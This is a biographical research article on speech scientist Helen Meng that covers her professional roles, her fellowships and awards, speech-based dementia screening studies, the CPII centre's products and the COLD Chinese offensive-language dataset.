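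That issue also contained a special section on deep learning, which Meng's group would soon apply to learners' speech. The section grew out of a collaboration that Deng had helped to arrange, so it is not clear how much credit Meng deserves as editor. In the same editorial, Deng mentioned talks about working with ACM, the main American computing society. The talks led to a merger with an ACM journal, which the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2013) announced during Deng's term. The merged journal published both the 2016 and 2017 papers on mispronunciation.

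Meng held other roles in the profession, though not all of them are as easy to date:

- **ISCA Distinguished Lecturer.** The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) elected Meng to this post in May 2015, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Professor Helen Meng elected Distinguished Lecturer of the International Speech Communication Association*.
- **ISCA Fellow Selection Committee.** ISCA names Meng among the committee's past members but gives no years.
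- **Guest editor.** Meng was one of five guest editors of a 2025 IEEE journal issue on speech and language in neurodegenerative disorders, a subject close to the group's later work on dementia screening. dblp lists their editorial.
- **"IEEE Board of Governors".** This title appears in CUHK's biography without a date. IEEE as a whole has a Board of Directors, while the Signal Processing Society has a Board of Governors, so CUHK probably means the society's board.

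### The IEEE and ISCA fellowships

IEEE elected Meng a fellow in 2013, and ISCA did so in 2016. Both organisations give this honour to a small number of members, who must be nominated by others.

A nominee for IEEE fellow must already be a senior member and have belonged to IEEE for at least five years, and nobody can nominate themselves. Evaluation has two stages, according to *Fellow Information*, a guide from IEEE's geoscience society. Experts in one of IEEE's specialist societies first assess the nominee. The IEEE Fellow Committee then ranks candidates from all fields against each other and recommends the best to the Board of Directors, according to IEEE's *Fellow Committee*. The number of new fellows in a year cannot exceed 0.1% of the voting members, a limit that the IEEE Education Society's *IEEE Fellow* also gives.

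ISCA is much smaller and started its fellows programme in 2007. Under its current rules, a candidate needs five years of membership and ten years of experience in the field. Any member can nominate a candidate, citing up to three major contributions and supplying three references from senior researchers. A committee of nine existing fellows chooses the new fellows, who cannot number more than a third of one percent of ISCA's membership each year. In 2025 the committee had to pick 8 people from 13 (ISCA, 2025), a high success rate only because few people are nominated.

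Six people became ISCA fellows in 2016. Both of Meng's doctoral supervisors at MIT were already fellows, Victor Zue since 2008 and Stephanie Seneff since 2012. The World Economic Forum profile describes Meng as one of 62 fellows worldwide, but ISCA's own list has 55 names through 2016.

The World Economic Forum profile gives the IEEE citation as "for contributions to spoken language and multimodal systems". A multimodal system accepts more than one kind of input, such as speech and mouse clicks. ISIS fits both parts of the citation, as does *Cross-Modality Semantic Integration*, a March 2009 paper by Pui-Yu Hui and Meng that dblp lists. The paper is about combining the meanings of different inputs to choose between possible interpretations of what the user wants.

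ISCA's citation is "for contributions to multilingual, multimodal human-computer interaction and language-learning technologies". The first part again fits ISIS, with its three languages. The language-learning part fits only the earlier papers on mispronunciation, such as the one from 2012, because the best-known results came out in January 2017, after her election. Neither citation names any papers, so these links are inferred from subject and date.

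### Awards for research and service

CUHK's biography of Meng lists several research awards from this period. In 2009, China's Ministry of Education gave her an award for research output in technology. In 2016, she received an IBM Faculty Award and was one of 32 academics worldwide to receive a Microsoft Research Outstanding Collaborator Award. She had by then worked with Microsoft for more than a decade through the joint laboratory at CUHK.

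In 2018, King Keung Wu, Meng and Yeung Yam won a best paper award at a conference on cognitive infocommunications in Budapest for a method of discovering topics in small collections of text. The subject is closer to the Stanley Ho centre's data analysis than to speech.

Meng's main award for service was the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 2019 Leo L. Beranek Meritorious Service Award, which she received "for exemplary service to and leadership in the Signal Processing Society". Thrasyvoulos Pappas, a former vice-president for publications, also received it, and the society planned to present the awards at its 2020 conference in Barcelona. The judges consider dedication, effort and contributions to the society, according to the society's *Leo L. Beranek Meritorious Service Award*.

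The citation does not specify the service, and the society used the same wording for other winners. Meng's editorship is the most likely reason for her award. Mari Ostendorf, who won in 2017, had also been vice-president for publications, and Abdelhak Zoubir, who won in 2018, had edited the society's magazine.

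## Dementia screening, AI safety research and current positions, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Hong Kong's Research Grants Council gave Meng's team a grant to build speech technology that screens for neurocognitive disorders, such as Alzheimer's disease. The grant came from the council's Theme-based Research Scheme (project T45-407/19N), and CUHK describes the project as the scheme's first in AI.

Doctors can look for these disorders with brain scans, spinal fluid tests or long interviews, but all are expensive and some are invasive. Recording someone talking is cheap, and language problems are often among the earliest symptoms. A person may pause for longer, repeat words or struggle to find the right one. Other signs appear only over a longer stretch of speech, when the speaker loses track of a story or tells its events out of order.

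In *Detecting Neurocognitive Disorders through Analyses of Topic Evolution and Cross-modal Consistency* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues studied these longer-range signs. They recorded 758 Cantonese speakers over 60, of whom 291 had a disorder. Each person looked through 15 cartoon pictures of a girl and her dog searching for a lost rabbit, then told the story one picture at a time. Healthy speakers generally followed the scenes in order, and most ended the story with the girl returning home, although the last pictures do not show this. People with a disorder more often missed details, called the goose a duck, or described each picture as if it were unrelated to the others.

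To measure this, Li and colleagues cut each transcript into 15 slices, roughly one per picture. They used a statistical model to identify the ten most typical words for each point in the story and counted how many appeared in the matching slice. They also built a neural network called TITAN, which compares the story with the pictures themselves. It builds on a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a picture and a fitting description. TITAN then learns which patterns of match and mismatch, in which order, are associated with a disorder.

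In a test on 100 people, TITAN scored 0.81 on a measure called AUC. Given one person with a disorder and one without, it would rate the first as more likely to be affected about 81% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the simpler word count scored 0.78. The speech recogniser was a weak point, with an error rate of about 34% on the Cantonese characters in a sample that the team checked. Across the whole collection, the people with a disorder were older on average (76 against 71), so age may explain some of the difference in how the two groups told the story.

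### Scoring a clinician's tests

In *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), with Meng as the last author, had language models score standard clinical tests, much as a human examiner would, instead of predicting a diagnosis directly from a transcript. Systems that learn to predict the diagnosis directly can pick up cues unrelated to the disease, such as dialect, and can't explain their answers to a doctor.

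The study used 402 Cantonese speakers aged 60 or over. Each had a session of about 90 minutes with a clinician, and professional assessors had labelled each as healthy or at risk of Alzheimer's. Kang and colleagues took six spoken tasks from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a common screening test, including naming pictures, repeatedly subtracting seven, and saying what a train and a bicycle have in common. Two more tasks came from a Hong Kong memory test, in which people try to recall a list of 16 words after 10 minutes and again after 30.

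The scoring works like this:

1. A language model reads the transcript of one task and picks out the answers that count. If the task is to name animals, it drops anything that isn't an animal and merges two names for the same one.
2. Ordinary program code does the counting.
3. A second language model checks the result against the transcript. If it finds a mistake, it sends the task back with an explanation, up to three times.
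4. The program compares the scores with those of people of similar age and education.

When code did the counting in the second step, the system's score for the 10-minute memory task matched the human score exactly for 94% of people, compared with 28% when the language model counted by itself. The model, Qwen3-8B, was small enough for the team to run on its own machines, and Kang and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes.

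They then trained a simple classifier on the scores of 334 people and tested it on the other 68. It classified 85.3% of them correctly. Standard clinical cut-offs, which required no training, classified 82.4% correctly. The table compares the classifier with three other methods. The counts of people are calculated from the published rates, which imply that 25 of the 68 were at risk.

| Method | At-risk people found (of 25) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 43) | Accuracy |
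|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features of language | 21 | 16 | 70.6% |
| Same language model, asked for a diagnosis directly | 20 | 15 | 70.6% |
| BERT, an older language model, reading the transcripts | 18 | 7 | 79.4% |
| New system with trained classifier | 18 | 3 | 85.3% |

The new system raised four fewer false alarms than BERT but found no more at-risk people, and four is a small number to base a ranking on. It missed seven at-risk people, more than the two least accurate methods did, and in screening a missed case may be worse than an unnecessary referral. The stronger argument for the system is that it can show a doctor which tasks a person failed and what they said.

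The test was also easier than real use would be, because people had transcribed the recordings by hand. If the assessors relied on the same test scores to assign the labels, some of the agreement was built in. Other researchers can't easily check, since privacy rules prevent the team from sharing the recordings.

Kang and colleagues credit funding from the 2019 grant, the Stanley Ho centre and the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII). This acknowledgement is better evidence than Meng's job title that the Stanley Ho centre has been active recently.

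### The Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence

CPII is larger than Meng's earlier centres and covers much more than speech. Its offices are at the Hong Kong Science Park, and InnoHK funds it. According to InnoHK's *Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence*, its research also includes computer vision and the use of AI to automate design, and it has laboratories for personalised fabrication and laser processing. Part of its job is to put research into use by licensing technology and working with spin-off companies.

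InnoHK says that CUHK established CPII in 2020, while CUHK reports a launch ceremony on 25 May 2022. InnoHK (2025) lists an "InnoHK Launch Ceremony" on the same day, so the event was probably a formal opening for the whole programme, held after CPII had started work.

Sources also differ on Meng's title. Integral Conversation's online profile, *Helen Meng*, calls Meng the founding director since 2020. CPII's biography, *Professor Helen MENG*, in a copy archived in October 2024, lists Meng as "Co-Director" since 2020. The centre's news items from 2024 call Meng "Centre Director", so the biography may be out of date, or Meng may have shared the post at first.

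CPII's most visible product is a meeting assistant that turns live speech into written summaries. CPII (2025) reported that Radio Television Hong Kong, the public broadcaster, had used it for the Financial Secretary's budget speech two years running. The broadcaster also used it for the Chief Executive's policy address in October 2024.

During the policy address, a recogniser turned the speech into text, and other components corrected recognition errors, added punctuation and translated the Cantonese into English. Every minute, a language model condensed the latest text into bullet points, which scrolled across the screen. Staff can give the recogniser a list of rare words and names that may come up. It handles Cantonese, English and Mandarin, even when speakers switch between them in mid-sentence, whereas users of ISIS, Meng's trilingual stockbroking system of 2001, had to choose a language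 before each request.

The centre used related technology on 20 May 2025 to subtitle and translate the installation of CUHK's new vice-chancellor, Dennis Lo, before an audience of more than 700. The meeting assistant was among the exhibits InnoHK (2026) highlighted from its pavilion at the InnoEX technology fair in April 2026.

A year earlier at the same fair, CPII showed a program that reads Cantonese text aloud in a personalised voice, with controls over how it speaks. InnoHK called it the first of its kind. The program combines two of Meng's earlier research subjects, Cantonese speech synthesis and the imitation of a particular voice.

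These announcements are publicity and include no error rates for any of the products. Repeated use on live television is reasonable evidence that the meeting assistant works well enough for a broadcaster, but it doesn't show how often the summaries are wrong.

### A school curriculum

Since 2019, Meng has helped bring AI into Hong Kong's secondary schools through the CUHK Jockey Club AI for the Future Project. She is a co-principal investigator of the project and chairs its curriculum development. According to the Integral Conversation profile, the project produced Hong Kong's first comprehensive AI curriculum for pupils below university level, which the government's Education Bureau adopted. CPII's biography says that a growing number of schools teach it.

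### Offensive language in Chinese

Language models learn from text written by people, including insults, and can produce insults of their own. In 2022, researchers who wanted to measure this in Chinese had few resources, because most of the data and detection software was in English. *COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) aimed to provide more. Meng is the sixth of the paper's seven authors. Most of the others worked at Tsinghua University, but Jingyan Zhou, one of the two joint first authors, was in Meng's department at CUHK.

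The team collected 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from two Chinese platforms, Zhihu and Weibo, and labelled each as offensive or not offensive. To save time, they labelled most of the training comments semi-automatically. They first trained a classifier on 500 hand-labelled comments, then used it to label a new batch and sort it into groups by score. People checked about a tenth of each group. If at least 90% of the checked labels were right, the whole group went into the training data; otherwise, people relabelled all of it. The team repeated this for six rounds.

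They labelled the 5,323 test comments more carefully, with three people judging each one and the majority deciding. They also sorted these comments into four finer categories: attacks on individuals, attacks on groups, "anti-bias" comments that argue against prejudice, and other harmless comments.

Deng and colleagues built the detector by further training a Chinese version of BERT on the labelled comments. It classified 81% of the test comments correctly, compared with 63% for Baidu's commercial text filter and 54%, hardly better than chance, for a list of about 14,000 banned words. A detector trained on English comments translated into Chinese was correct on only 60%, which supports the case for collecting Chinese data.

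The new detector classified only 38% of anti-bias comments correctly. A typical one says that women often face discrimination at work but that this is wrong. The detector's classification tended to depend on the first half alone. A platform that used the detector to delete comments automatically would remove many that argue against prejudice.

The team then gave comments from the collection to several Chinese language models as prompts and used the detector to classify the replies. The worst model, CPM-Generate, produced offensive replies 32% of the time overall, 43% for offensive prompts and 21% for harmless ones. EVA, a dialogue model, had an overall rate of 11%. Deng and colleagues suggested that EVA did better because its developers had filtered its training data more strictly, and because CPM-Generate's longer replies were more likely to contain something offensive.

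Anti-bias prompts were surprisingly likely to trigger offensive replies. In further tests on CPM-Generate, the team found that negative words and the names of certain groups, such as feminists, both raised the risk. Even "not disgust" produced more offensive text than "not like". People arguing against prejudice tend to use both, since they have to name the group and the prejudice.

The detector misreads anti-bias comments, so it could also misjudge the models' replies to them. To check its rates, the team had people judge the replies to 100 of the prompts. The overall rates from these human judgments were 31% for CPM-Generate and 11% for EVA, very close to the detector's. That makes the ranking of the models more believable, but 100 prompts are too few to settle the comparisons between types of prompt.

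The models are now several generations old, so the rates are of little use for judging current systems. Researchers still use the COLD comments, however, and *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) takes them as its main dataset. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, counts COLD among the first benchmarks of its kind but warns that insults change and the data may no longer match what people write online.

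### Public statements on AI

Meng has spoken publicly more about what AI can do for people than about its dangers. CUHK (2023) interviewed Meng for its *Bulletin*, largely about healthcare. Meng argued that technology could take over part of the work of screening, diagnosis and monitoring, so that trained staff could "focus on the people who really need their support". This would make services faster and cheaper and extend them to more people. The dementia project is an attempt to do this. According to the article, older people in Hong Kong who have trouble communicating also lack suitable AI tools in Cantonese.

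Unequal access was also the theme of Meng's inaugural lecture as Patrick Huen Wing Ming Professor, which CUHK announced in December 2021. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "Bridging the digital divide: building inclusive and fair speech and language technology". Some of her research fits that description, including a 2020 paper that used voice conversion to reconstruct the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes them hard to understand.

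Meng's involvement in work on AI risks and governance is better documented than her views on them. She moderated a lecture on ethical AI by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though this doesn't mean she agreed with him. CUHK and CPII organised the lecture as part of a series on AI ethics and governance. CPII's biography also lists her as a member of a working group on AI for children, and the centre's official mission includes promoting ethical AI. None of this shows her own position on how governments should regulate AI.

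### Posts in December 2026

Meng's main post is the Patrick Huen Wing Ming professorship in SEEM. She was appointed no later than 2021, when CUHK announced her inaugural lecture, but the exact year is uncertain. Her department biography still listed the title in July 2026.

Meng's directorship of CPII is almost as well supported. The latest dated event at which the centre calls her its director is a visit by an American delegation in December 2024. InnoHK's undated page on CPII still lists her on the centre's team, and no source mentions a successor.

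According to her Integral Conversation profile, Meng "most recently" joined the Hong Kong government's Digital Economy Development Committee, which the Financial Secretary chairs, and leads its sub-group on cultivating talent. The profile is undated, so these roles may have ended.

CUHK's department biography lists many more roles, including ones on the Research Grants Council and a government committee on sharing electronic health records, but it is a poor guide to which ones Meng still holds. It introduces several with the words "has served or is serving", and it still lists a seat on the council of the Open University of Hong Kong, which changed its name in 2021. Without a dated notice for any of these roles, only the professorship and CPII belong on a list of Meng's current posts.
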